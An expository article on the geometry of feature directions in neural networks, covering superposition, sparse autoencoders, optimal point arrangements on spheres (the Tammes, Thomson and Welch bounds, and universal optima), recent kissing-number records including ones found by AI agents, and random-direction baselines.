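# How neural networks space their features: packing, uniformity and overlap in high-dimensional representations

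## Which vectors are compared, and in what space

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of d numbers, called its activations, which marks a point in d-dimensional space. We can then measure how far apart points and directions in that space are. A large language model typically has a few thousand dimensions per layer, but a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and word fragments, and presumably far more concepts to represent. At most d directions can be at right angles to one another, so any larger set must include some that overlap. The question is whether training spreads the directions as widely as the space permits, about as widely as random placement would, or less widely than that. Mathematicians have long studied how to spread points over a sphere, and their results provide a standard of comparison.

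The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Dividing a vector by its length gives a unit vector, which points the same way and lies on the unit sphere. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The overlap of two unit vectors is their inner product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors coincide, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point opposite ways. For example, the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.6 and are about 53 degrees apart.

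### Concepts as directions

Much of the interest in these angles rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French". In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made popular, each feature i has its own direction wᵢ, and the activation vector h is a weighted sum of n such directions:

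h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present in the input. The activations are linear in the feature values, but the features themselves may be very complicated functions of the input. The idea predates its name, since word vectors of the early 2010s already satisfied relations such as king − man + woman ≈ queen, which suggested one direction for gender and another for royalty. Another, practical reason to expect networks to represent features as directions is that a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can respond to a direction in a single step.

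Some evidence supports the linear representation hypothesis, but it is uneven. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists linear representations of sentiment, geography and truthfulness, among others, and then a number of failures. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. Researchers also used linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to activations, to read the stones on the board from a network trained on the board game Othello. The probes were 62–75% accurate at telling black from white and 99% accurate at telling the player's own stones from the opponent's, so the same activations can look linear or not depending on which property is probed. Some features have no single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports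 that the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset.

Such circles are compatible with the additive picture. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 definition, conceded that two claims were combined in it. The first is that features are one-dimensional, and the second is that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He regards the second claim as the one that matters, and a circle can satisfy it. Whether features are one-dimensional still affects how to interpret measurements of spacing. Neighbouring points on a circle or curve are nearly parallel because they represent similar things, so a small angle between them does not indicate bad packing.

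### Superposition on a single axis

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions from which a decoder can still read the feature values. Because any large set of vectors overlaps, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by both the overlap and a stated accuracy of recovery. This definition also distinguishes superposition from a single neuron responding to several features, which can happen even when the features' directions don't overlap. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons, for example, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions still have zero overlap, and rotating them back restores one feature per neuron.

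Shi and colleagues work out in full the smallest case of superposition, which has two features, f₁ and f₂, and one dimension. Each feature is 1 (present) with probability p and 0 (absent) otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1 on the same axis, so the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder uses a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. It reconstructs f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

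When only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the decoder returns 1 and 0. When only the second is present, h is −1 and the decoder returns 0 and 1. When neither is present, it returns two zeros. The decoder is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel, h is 0, and it again returns two zeros. That happens with probability p². If each feature is present on one input in a hundred, the error occurs on one input in ten thousand, and the decoder explains about 99% of each feature's variance (the general formula is 1 − p/(1 − p)). A network that reserved the axis for one feature and always returned 0 for the other would have an expected squared error of p. Sharing the axis gives an expected squared error of 2p² over the two features together, which is lower whenever p is below one half.

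A linear reader does much worse on the same code. Its best score for the first feature is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the score is exactly one half, however rare the features are. The first feature is absent at both h = 0 and h = −1, but a sloped line has different values at these two points, whereas the ReLU outputs 0 at both.

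The overlap in this example is −1, the largest possible in absolute value, but with the ReLU it does almost no harm. The effect of an overlap therefore depends on its sign and on how the features are read out, as well as on its size. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks trained on rarely active features learn to arrange them in such opposite pairs, and in polygons and polyhedra as they store more features.

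The inner product of h with the unit vector wᵢ equals fᵢ plus an interference term for every other active feature j, which is fⱼ multiplied by the overlap of wᵢ and wⱼ. If k features are active on an input, at most k − 1 of them interfere with the readout of any one active feature, which is why directions can be packed more closely when their features are rarely active.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the direction along which a network stores a feature from the probe, the vector used to read it. The two need not be the same. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), so the two directions overlap by 0.6. The probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) still recover both features exactly, because each is at right angles to the other feature's direction. When there are more features than dimensions, no set of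 linear probes can remove all interference, but the interference still comes from the overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's direction. The overlap between two feature directions measures this interference only when the probes are those same directions.

### Three kinds of vector

Researchers have studied the spacing of three kinds of object, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

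Feature directions are the vectors wᵢ in the sum above. We don't know how many any large network has. Several are active on the same input, so a good arrangement has to account for sums of directions as well as each direction alone.

Class vectors and token vectors belong to the output layer. An image classifier has one vector for each class, and a language model has one for each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, so n, the number of vectors, is known exactly. LLaMA-2 has about 32,000. The network scores each candidate by the inner product of its vector with the last layer's activations, then turns the scores into probabilities. The prediction is correct as long as the right candidate has the highest score.

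Embeddings are the activation vectors of individual inputs, one for each image or sentence. Some of them should lie close together because their inputs are similar.

A result about one of these does not carry over to another. Features along three perpendicular axes are perfectly spaced, but embeddings that combine them can still be almost parallel. If every input contains the first feature at strength 10, an input that also has the second at strength 1 sits at (10, 1, 0), and one that has the third instead sits at (10, 0, 1). After scaling to unit length, the overlap of these two embeddings is 0.99.

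The objects may also lie in different spaces, even when those spaces have the same number of dimensions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that a language model's predictions depend only on inner products between token vectors and context vectors (the activations for a context). One can therefore apply any invertible linear map to the token vectors, and the compensating inverse map to the context vectors, without changing any prediction, but the angles between token vectors can change. For example, the token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but if the first coordinate is doubled in every token vector and halved in every context vector, their overlap becomes 0.6. Training on the predictions alone gives no reason to prefer either version. Park and colleagues respond by choosing a different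 inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and the gender it refers to, are perpendicular. This requirement still leaves a family of inner products to choose from.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, extend the argument to other parts of a network. In attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the words of a text to each other, one can transform the "query" and "key" vectors in the same compensating way without changing the function the network computes, so ordinary cosines between these vectors depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights is used. That transformation does not affect the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Yao and colleagues also require an explicit map from one space to the other before comparing vectors from different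 spaces. They accept that the angles are facts about the specific weights that training returns, but argue that anyone who attributes the angles to something more general than a single training run has to show that they recur across runs. Most studies of spacing still use the ordinary cosine, which is reasonable as long as one remembers that it is a convention.

### Estimating feature directions with sparse autoencoders

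In a small artificial network, the experimenter chooses the features and can look up their directions in the weights. The features of a large trained network aren't known in advance, so researchers usually substitute vectors from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary.

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes a long list of non-negative coefficients from the activation vector h, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by the corresponding dictionary vector, then adds the results and a constant vector to approximate h. Training reduces the squared difference between h and the approximation. To keep the coefficients sparse, designers either add a penalty on them or keep only the largest few. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026),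 for example, used dictionaries of 16,384 vectors for one layer of GPT-2, with 64 in use at a time. Researchers usually scale the dictionary vectors to unit length and take them as estimates of feature directions.

These estimates depend partly on the SAE's random starting point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 such SAEs that differed only in that respect. On average, a vector from one dictionary had a counterpart in about three quarters of the others. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports less agreement in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B, where only 30% of the 131,000 vectors were common to different starting points. The two figures do not conflict, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. Gerasimov and colleagues counted any overlap of at least 0.7 as a match, which allows an angle of up to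 46 degrees. That is a loose criterion for a test of packing, which may need to detect small differences in overlap. They also found that the vectors that fail to reappear span much the same subspace in every run, so the runs seem to differ in how they divide that subspace into vectors.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) also calls the choice of dictionary size subjective, and questions whether ever larger dictionaries will converge on one definitive set of units. Even large dictionaries miss features. Olah noted in 2024 that an SAE with 13 million features had found some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude, the model being analysed, also had information about the city's small coffee shops. He guessed that the true number of features was at least a hundred times larger. The number of features n, and therefore the load n/d (features per dimension),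 is unknown for real language models.

Some properties of a dictionary come from the method used to learn it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that dictionaries often contain both a vector and its near opposite, and that most SAEs allow only positive coefficients. Such a pair could be two rarely active features on one axis, as in the example above, or one property with positive and negative values that the SAE had to split in two. The overlap is close to −1 in either case. Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random initial values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The spacing of such a dictionary is largely set by the random initialization, so a good score doesn't show that the angles between its vectors reflect the network under study.

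### The two reference arrangements

Raw overlaps can mislead even when the directions are right. Park and colleagues found that concepts which can vary independently were close to perpendicular under their inner product in LLaMA-2, and took this as evidence that the inner product reflects meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objected that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including places where it should not. This happens because, as Lee and colleagues explain, even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space of many dimensions.

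Observed overlaps should therefore be compared, at the same n and d, with both the mathematical limits on how small overlaps can be in the best possible arrangement and the random baseline, which is the overlaps among n independent random directions. If learned vectors overlap less than the baseline, that is evidence that something in training pushes them apart. If they only match it, there may be no such push, even if the vectors look nearly perpendicular. More overlap than the baseline does not necessarily mean training failed, since related concepts may lie close together for good reason.

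## Optimal ways to spread points on a sphere

Mathematicians measure the spread of n points on a sphere in several ways, of which work on neural networks mostly uses three. The best arrangement depends on the measure. The Tammes problem is to maximise the smallest distance between any two points. In energy minimisation, the points are modelled as particles that repel one another, and the goal is to minimise the total repulsion. In frame theory, the study of sets of vectors that span a space with some redundancy, the goal is to minimise the total squared overlap. A few very symmetric arrangements are optimal by all three measures, but most are not, so a set of learned vectors can be nearly optimal by one measure and poor by another.

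### The three criteria

Let w₁, …, wₙ be unit vectors in d dimensions, and write ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ for the overlap of two of them. Their squared distance depends only on that overlap:

|wᵢ − wⱼ|² = 2 − 2⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩

Moving the closest pair apart therefore means lowering the largest overlap. The Tammes problem is to minimise

α = max ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ over all pairs i ≠ j

The problem is named after a botanist who studied the spacing of pores on pollen grains. In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) call a set that minimises α a spherical code, though other writers use the term for any finite set of points on a sphere. Only the closest pairs affect α, so an optimal set may contain a "rattler", a point with no neighbour at the smallest distance, which can move a little without changing α.

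An energy counts every pair. One chooses a decreasing function f of the squared distance and minimises

E = Σ f(|wᵢ − wⱼ|²) over all pairs i < j

In the Thomson problem, the points are equal electric charges on an ordinary sphere, and each pair contributes 1 divided by its distance. Riesz energies extend this to any dimension, and each pair contributes 1 divided by its distance to the power s, for some s > 0. As s grows, the closest pairs dominate the sum, so the Tammes problem is the limit of the Riesz problems for large s. At s = 100, a pair at distance 1 contributes nearly 14,000 times as much as a pair at distance 1.1. In the Gaussian energy, which is also used as a training loss for embeddings, each pair contributes e^(−c|wᵢ − wⱼ|²) for some c > 0. This energy stays finite even when two points coincide.

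The last criterion is the frame potential, the total squared overlap:

FP = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

The double sum includes the terms with i = j, which add up to n. Squaring removes the sign of the overlap, which changes the best arrangement even for two vectors in a plane. The Tammes and Thomson solutions put the vectors at opposite ends of a diameter, which gives the highest possible frame potential. The frame potential is lowest when they are at right angles.

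### The Welch bound and the frames that meet it

How small can the total squared overlap be? The answer depends only on n and d, and a short calculation gives it.

The n vectors form the columns of a d × n matrix W. The Gram matrix G = WᵀW is the n × n table of all their overlaps, with ones on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of G sum to n because the eigenvalues of a matrix always add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. None of them is negative, and at most d are nonzero because the vectors lie in d dimensions. We call the d largest λ₁, …, λ_d.

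For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so FP = λ₁² + … + λ_d². Numbers with a fixed sum have the least sum of squares when they are all equal. Here that means n/d each, which gives

FP ≥ d · (n/d)² = n²/d

Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves the total for distinct vectors:

Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² over i ≠ j ≥ n²/d − n = n(n − d)/d

There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the mean squared overlap is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest squared overlap is at least the mean, and hence the coherence μ, the largest absolute overlap, satisfies

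μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, which holds for n ≥ d. When n is much larger than d, the right-hand side is close to 1/√d, so it is small in high dimensions. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions it is 0.0146, which means at least one pair must be about 0.8 degrees or more away from a right angle.

The mean squared overlap reaches its limit exactly when the d eigenvalues are equal, that is, when WWᵀ = (n/d)I, where I is the identity matrix. A set of unit vectors that meets this condition is a unit-length tight frame. It covers all directions equally, because the squared overlaps of any unit vector x with the n frame vectors sum to n/d. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) explains that tight frames are useful in practice because one can rebuild any vector x from its inner products with the frame, by adding up ⟨x, wᵢ⟩wᵢ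 and multiplying by d/n. Unit-length tight frames exist whenever n is at least d.

The coherence reaches its lower bound only when the largest squared overlap equals the mean, which requires all the absolute overlaps to be the same. A tight frame with this property is called an equiangular tight frame (ETF). The simplest example with n > d is three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Every pair has an overlap of −1/2, so the squared overlap is 1/4, which equals the bound (3 − 2)/(2 · 2).

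Real ETFs with n > d can exist only if n is at most d(d + 1)/2. To see why, form the d × d matrix wᵢwᵢᵀ for each vector wᵢ, whose entries are the products of pairs of its coordinates. These matrices are symmetric, so they lie in a space of dimension d(d + 1)/2. If we treat them as long vectors, the inner product of wᵢwᵢᵀ and wⱼwⱼᵀ is ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩², which in an ETF is μ² when i ≠ j and 1 when i = j. The n × n table of these inner products has eigenvalues 1 − μ² and 1 + (n − 1)μ². Both are positive when μ is below 1, so the n matrices are linearly independent, and n cannot exceed the dimension of the space.

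Some ETFs reach this limit. The six long diagonals of an icosahedron do so in three dimensions, with absolute overlaps of 1/√5, or about 0.45. So do 28 vectors in seven dimensions, with absolute overlaps of 1/3, and 276 vectors in 23 dimensions, with overlaps of 1/5. For most n and d below the limit, however, no ETF exists. Ivanitskiy and colleagues rule out many cases using a duality, under which an ETF of n vectors in d dimensions exists if and only if one of n vectors exists in n − d dimensions. An ETF of five vectors in three dimensions, for instance, would require one of five vectors in two dimensions, where the limit is three. Where no ETF exists, the Welch bound on coherence still holds, but no arrangement reaches it.

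### Tight frames with coinciding vectors

A tight frame has the least total squared overlap, but its vectors need not be well separated. For example, using each of the perpendicular unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) twice gives four vectors with a frame potential of 8, because the four diagonal terms contribute 4 and the two coinciding pairs contribute 2 each. This equals the minimum, n²/d = 16/2 = 8, so the set is optimal. Four unit vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees have the same frame potential but are all at least 45 degrees apart.

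The same thing happens in any dimension. Stacking m copies of one orthonormal basis (d perpendicular unit vectors) gives WWᵀ = mI and n = md, so the set is a tight frame. Its coherence is 1, the worst possible value. A network that used these vectors as feature directions would give m different features the same direction, and no decoder could determine from the activations which of them was present. A mean squared overlap at the Welch limit is therefore evidence that the vectors cover the space evenly, but not that neighbours are far apart. Measuring their separation requires the largest overlap or the full distribution of overlaps.

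### Points and lines

The vectors w and −w are as far apart as two points on a sphere can be, but they lie on the same line through the centre. The Tammes and Thomson problems concern points, while the frame potential and the coherence concern lines, because replacing any vector with its opposite does not change either quantity.

The best arrangement of six vectors in three dimensions depends on whether they are treated as points or lines. The best six points are the vertices of an octahedron, which lie at both ends of three perpendicular axes, with no two closer than 90 degrees. But opposite vertices lie on the same line, so the six points give only three lines and the coherence is 1. The best six lines are those joining opposite vertices of an icosahedron, where every two lines are about 63 degrees apart. Unit vectors along these six lines form a tight frame, as do the six octahedron vertices.

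Any problem about lines can be turned into one about points by taking both ends of each line. The largest overlap between two different points among these 2n is the coherence of the original n vectors. Opposite points have overlap −1, which doesn't affect the maximum. The 28 lines in seven dimensions become 56 points, and the 276 lines in 23 dimensions become 552.

Whether to model a neural network's features as points or lines depends on how the network reads them. With a linear readout, an overlap of −0.5 causes as much interference as one of 0.5, so lines are the right model. Points are the better model for a network that reads rarely active features through a ReLU, because opposite directions interfere little, as in the two-feature example above. Comparing such a network's feature directions with the Welch bound on coherence would be misleading, because coherence treats opposite directions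 as if they were identical.

### Rankin's results for small sets of points

In 1955, Robert Rankin published a full solution to the Tammes problem for n points when n is at most 2d.

The solution for n up to d + 1 is a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle or a tetrahedron, in which all points are equally far apart. The proof uses the squared length of the sum of all the vectors, which equals n plus the sum of the overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors. This squared length cannot be negative, so the average overlap is at least −1/(n − 1). The largest overlap is at least the average, so α ≥ −1/(n − 1). Equality holds only when all overlaps are the same and the vectors sum to zero, which is possible for at most d + 1 vectors in d dimensions. A simplex with exactly d + 1 points is also an ETF, with absolute overlaps of 1/d, so the same arrangement is optimal for both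 points and lines. This arrangement is important in the study of trained classifiers.

With one more point, the best possible largest overlap jumps to zero. To prove that α is at least 0, we assume that d + 2 vectors have only negative overlaps and set one of them, v, aside. The remaining d + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so some combination of them adds up to zero. We move the terms with negative coefficients to the other side, so that all coefficients are positive. If both sides contain vectors, the inner product of the two sides is negative, because every overlap is. But the two sides are equal, so their inner product can't be negative. If only one side contains vectors, that side is zero, yet its inner product with v is negative. Both cases are impossible, so α is at least 0.

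An overlap of zero remains possible up to n = 2d, where the solution is the cross polytope (also called the orthoplex), which has a point at each end of every axis. With more points, α must be positive. In three dimensions, four points can all be 109.5 degrees apart, but with five or six points the smallest angle can be at most 90 degrees. In a thousand dimensions the drop is tiny, from 90.06 degrees for 1,001 points to 90 degrees for 1,002 to 2,000 points.

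In d dimensions, sets of n points with n between d + 2 and 2d usually have more than one optimal arrangement. Alcala and colleagues restate a known classification: the points fall into groups that lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces, and at least n − d of these groups have one more point than their subspace has dimensions. For example, six points in four dimensions can form either two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes or a tetrahedron and an opposite pair on the remaining axis, and the largest overlap is 0 in both arrangements.

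### Five points in three dimensions

Five points on an ordinary sphere are the smallest case in which the three criteria clearly favour different arrangements. The table compares four arrangements. The first is a triangular bipyramid, with two points at the poles and three in an equilateral triangle on the equator. The two pyramids have one point at the top and four in a horizontal square below the centre. The Thomson energy counts each pair once, while the total squared overlap is the full frame potential, which counts each pair twice and includes each point's overlap with itself.

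| Arrangement | Largest overlap | Thomson energy | Total squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular bipyramid | 0 | 6.475 | 8.5 |
| Octahedron without one corner | 0 | 6.657 | 9 |
| Pyramid, base 0.24 below the centre | 0.06 | 6.484 | 8.61 |
| Pyramid, base 0.41 below the centre | 0.17 | 6.577 | 8.33 |

Richard Schwartz proved in 2013, with the help of a computer, that the triangular bipyramid solves the Thomson problem for five points. Its energy is only 0.009, or about 0.14%, lower than that of the best square pyramid.

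The bipyramid is also a solution of the Tammes problem, but one of infinitely many. Every solution has two opposite poles and three points on the equator. The equatorial points must be at least 90 degrees apart but can otherwise slide along the equator. They may form an equilateral triangle, which gives the bipyramid, or sit at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, which gives an octahedron without one corner. The second arrangement has a noticeably higher Thomson energy than the bipyramid.

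Neither is optimal by squared overlap. The bipyramid's frame potential is 8.5 (5 from the diagonal, 2 from the opposite poles and 1.5 from the triangle), while the minimum is 25/3, or about 8.33. The squared coordinates of its five points sum to 2 along the polar axis and 1.5 along each of the other two, whereas in a tight frame they sum to 5/3 along every axis. No solution of the Tammes problem for five points is a tight frame, because each includes two opposite poles, which alone contribute 2 along their axis. The second pyramid is a tight frame, but four of its pairs of points are only about 80 degrees apart.

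The optimal spacing of five points depends on the criterion, so comparing it with the directions in a small network requires knowing which criterion the network's training resembles.

### Arrangements that are optimal for many energies at once

Some arrangements avoid this conflict. Cohn and Kumar (2006), in *Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres*, call a set universally optimal if it has the least energy for every completely monotonic function f of the squared distance. Such a function is non-negative and decreasing, its slope flattens as the distance grows, and its higher derivatives alternate in sign. The functions that define the Gaussian energies and the Riesz energies with s > 0 are all completely monotonic. A universally optimal set also solves the Tammes problem, because minimizing the Riesz energy becomes the Tammes problem in the limit of large s.

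Cohn and Kumar simplify the test with a family of basic energies, f(r) = (4 − r)ᵏ for k = 0, 1, 2, …, where r is the squared distance. A set is universally optimal if and only if it is optimal for every k. This family also connects the three criteria, since 4 − r equals 2 + 2⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩. For k = 1, any set whose vectors sum to zero is optimal. For k = 2, the energy consists of a constant, a term that depends on the length of the vectors' sum, and the frame potential. For very large k, the energy depends mainly on the distance between the closest points.

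No arrangement of five points in three dimensions is universally optimal. The only candidate among the Tammes solutions is the bipyramid with an equilateral triangle on the equator. At k = 7 its energy is 771, counting each pair once, but a square pyramid with a suitably chosen base has a lower energy of about 762. Cohn and Kumar also prove that no universally optimal set in d dimensions has more than d + 1 but fewer than 2d points.

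Their proof for the simplex shows how one arrangement can be best for so many energies. All squared distances in a simplex of n points equal r₀ = 2 + 2/(n − 1). A convex function f lies on or above its tangent line at r₀, so replacing f by this tangent never raises the energy of a set. The resulting energy depends only on the sum of the squared distances. Over ordered pairs, this sum is 2n² minus twice the squared length of the sum of the vectors, so it is at most 2n². The simplex reaches this maximum and, because the tangent slopes downward, has the lowest energy under the tangent. Its energy under f is the same, since f and the tangent agree at r₀, so no other set can have a lower energy under f.

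For arrangements with several distances, Cohn and Kumar replace the tangent line with a polynomial that touches f at those distances. This works for what they call sharp configurations. A configuration is sharp if it has m different overlaps between distinct points and every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. The octahedron is sharp because it has two overlaps, 0 and −1, and matches the sphere's averages up to degree 3.

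The known universal optima include the regular polygons, the simplices, the cross polytopes, the icosahedron and a set of 120 points in four dimensions. They also include an infinite family built from prime powers and exceptional cases such as 56 points in seven dimensions, 240 in eight and 196,560 in 24. The 240 points come from the E₈ lattice and the 196,560 from the Leech lattice, two unusually symmetric grids of points. The list is complete for the ordinary sphere, where the largest universal optimum is the icosahedron.

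The conditions on f are needed. Cohn and Kumar give a decreasing, convex energy for which the best arrangement of twelve points in three dimensions places three points at each corner of a tetrahedron, instead of forming an icosahedron. Repulsion alone therefore doesn't guarantee separate points. Similarly, the stacked bases minimize squared overlap even though many of their vectors coincide.

### How rarely the optimum is known

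Universal optimality seems to be rare. In *Experimental study of energy-minimizing point configurations on spheres*, Ballinger, Blekherman and colleagues (2008) searched all 812 combinations of n points in d dimensions with d ≥ 4 and 2d + 1 ≤ n ≤ 64. For each combination, they started from random positions at least 1,000 times and moved the points to reduce their energy. They found only two new candidates for universal optimality, 40 points in ten dimensions and 64 points in 14, and had no proof for either. At the time, the only known universal optima in dimensions 9 to 20 were simplices and cross polytopes, and Ballinger and colleagues did not know whether others exist.

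Finding the optimum for a single energy is hard too, because downhill search often stops at a local minimum. Cohn and Kumar describe 24 points in four dimensions under a repulsion of 1/r. A highly symmetric arrangement, the 24-cell, has an energy of 334, but more than 90% of random starts ended at a different arrangement whose energy was only slightly higher, about 334.1. For 120 points in four dimensions, their experiments suggested more than 5,000 distinct local minima. Neural networks also train by moving downhill from random starting values, so even if a network's loss matched one of these energies exactly, training might leave its vectors in a good arrangement that is not the best one.

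Much of the effort to find better arrangements goes into kissing numbers. The kissing number in d dimensions is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The points of contact must be at least 60 degrees apart, so finding the kissing number is the reverse of the Tammes problem, with the largest overlap fixed at 1/2 and the number of points n maximised. Mathematicians know the exact values only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, where they are 2, 6, 12, 24, 240 and 196,560. In other dimensions they have a lower bound from the best arrangement found so far and an upper bound from a proof.

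AI systems have raised several of these lower bounds since 2025. In dimension 11, the record stood at 582 for about forty years, until the mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov reached 592 by searching only among highly symmetric arrangements. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, then raised the record to 593. Ganzhinov thought the bound was still weak and could go well beyond 600, according to *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, an article from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology.

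The record then rose to 604 on EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents publish solutions and build on one another's work. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent first used numerical optimisation to bring a set of 594 points very close to a valid arrangement. In the agent's scaling, most inner products were almost whole numbers, so it rounded them to get an exact solution. The arrangements with 594 to 600 points shared 496 vectors, which helped agents find larger ones.

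Gains on the classical problems were much smaller. For the Tammes problem with 50 points on an ordinary sphere, agents on EinsteinArena raised the smallest distance between points from AlphaEvolve's 0.5134719 to 0.5134721. For the Thomson problem with 282 points, they had found no improvement by May 2026.

People have also continued to set records. Cohn and Li (2024) improved the bounds in dimensions 17 to 21, where John Leech's 1967 constructions had held the record. Ho (2026), in *A new lower bound for the kissing number in 19 dimensions*, then raised their result in dimension 19 by 256 points to 11,948. In dimension 12, the record had been 840 points since 1971. Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun (2026), in *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12*, found that parts of many 840-point arrangements can move while all the points stay at least 60 degrees apart. They used this freedom to design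 starting positions, minimised a logarithmic Riesz energy from there, and obtained 841 points.

In higher dimensions, the records have changed within weeks. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, reported new bounds in 19 dimensions from Qiushi Engine, a system of AI agents that carried out the searches and the mathematical analysis. The gains ranged from one point in dimension 25, bringing the total to 197,580, to 8,736 points in dimension 43. Less than a month later, Lin (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32–35 and 37–39*, improved seven of these bounds, raising the one in dimension 38 from 591,900 to 605,322. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) followed, using search code that an AI agent wrote and ran. Anyone can check a proposed arrangement by computing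 its overlaps, but this does not prove that no larger arrangement exists.

The gaps between the best known arrangements and the upper bounds remain wide. In dimension 32, Lin's arrangement has 352,320 points and the best upper bound is 3,162,316, about nine times as many. By dimension 39 the ratio is 49. For the Tammes problem itself, Cohn's *Table of spherical codes* (2024) lists the best arrangements he knows of with up to 1,024 points in up to 32 dimensions. A language model may have 32,000 token vectors in 4,096 dimensions, far outside any such table. Nobody knows the best arrangement at that size, so in practice arrangements are compared with a general limit such as the Welch bound, which even the best one may not reach.

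## How well random directions are already spread

A random direction in d dimensions is a point drawn uniformly at random from the unit sphere. We can generate one by drawing d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and dividing the vector by its length. The overlaps among such directions form the random baseline.

### The overlap of two random directions

Because the sphere looks the same from every side, we can rotate it until the first vector lies along the first axis. The overlap of the two vectors is then the second vector's first coordinate. This coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is zero. The squares of all d coordinates add to 1 and have equal means, so each has mean 1/d. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d in size, which is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.1 in 100 and 0.0156 in 4,096. Two vectors with an overlap of 0.0156 are 0.9 degrees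 from perpendicular.

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) give the full distribution of overlaps between random directions in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. In d dimensions, the probability density of an overlap x is proportional to (1 − x²)^((d−3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so all overlaps from −1 to 1 are equally likely. In high dimensions the density is close to a normal curve with standard deviation 1/√d, and about 95% of pairs in 4,096 dimensions are within 1.8 degrees of a right angle. Overlaps can be much larger in lower dimensions. Cai and colleagues calculate that the largest overlap among 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions can be 0.615 by chance.

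The overlaps in a random set are also pairwise independent. Knowing the overlap of the first and second vectors, for example, doesn't help predict the overlap of the first and third. (The three overlaps among three vectors are not jointly independent, since two vectors very close to a third must be close to each other.) Pairwise independence makes the mean squared overlap of a large set very predictable. A single squared overlap has a variance of about 2/d², and averaging over all pairs divides this variance by the number of pairs. A set of 65,536 vectors has 2.1 billion pairs, so its mean squared overlap varies by about 0.003% from one random set to the next.

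### Random sets and the Welch bound

The Welch bound puts the lowest possible mean squared overlap at (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The random value is 1/d, so the ratio of random to optimal is

(n − 1)/(n − d)

In high dimensions this ratio is about 2 with two vectors per dimension, 1.07 with 16 and 1.01 with 100. By this measure, random sets are far from optimal when n is close to d but nearly optimal when n is much larger than d.

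The table gives the figures for 65,536 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a plausible size for a language model's vocabulary.

| | Welch limit | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared overlap | 0.000229 | 0.000244 |
| Largest absolute overlap | 0.015 | about 0.10 |

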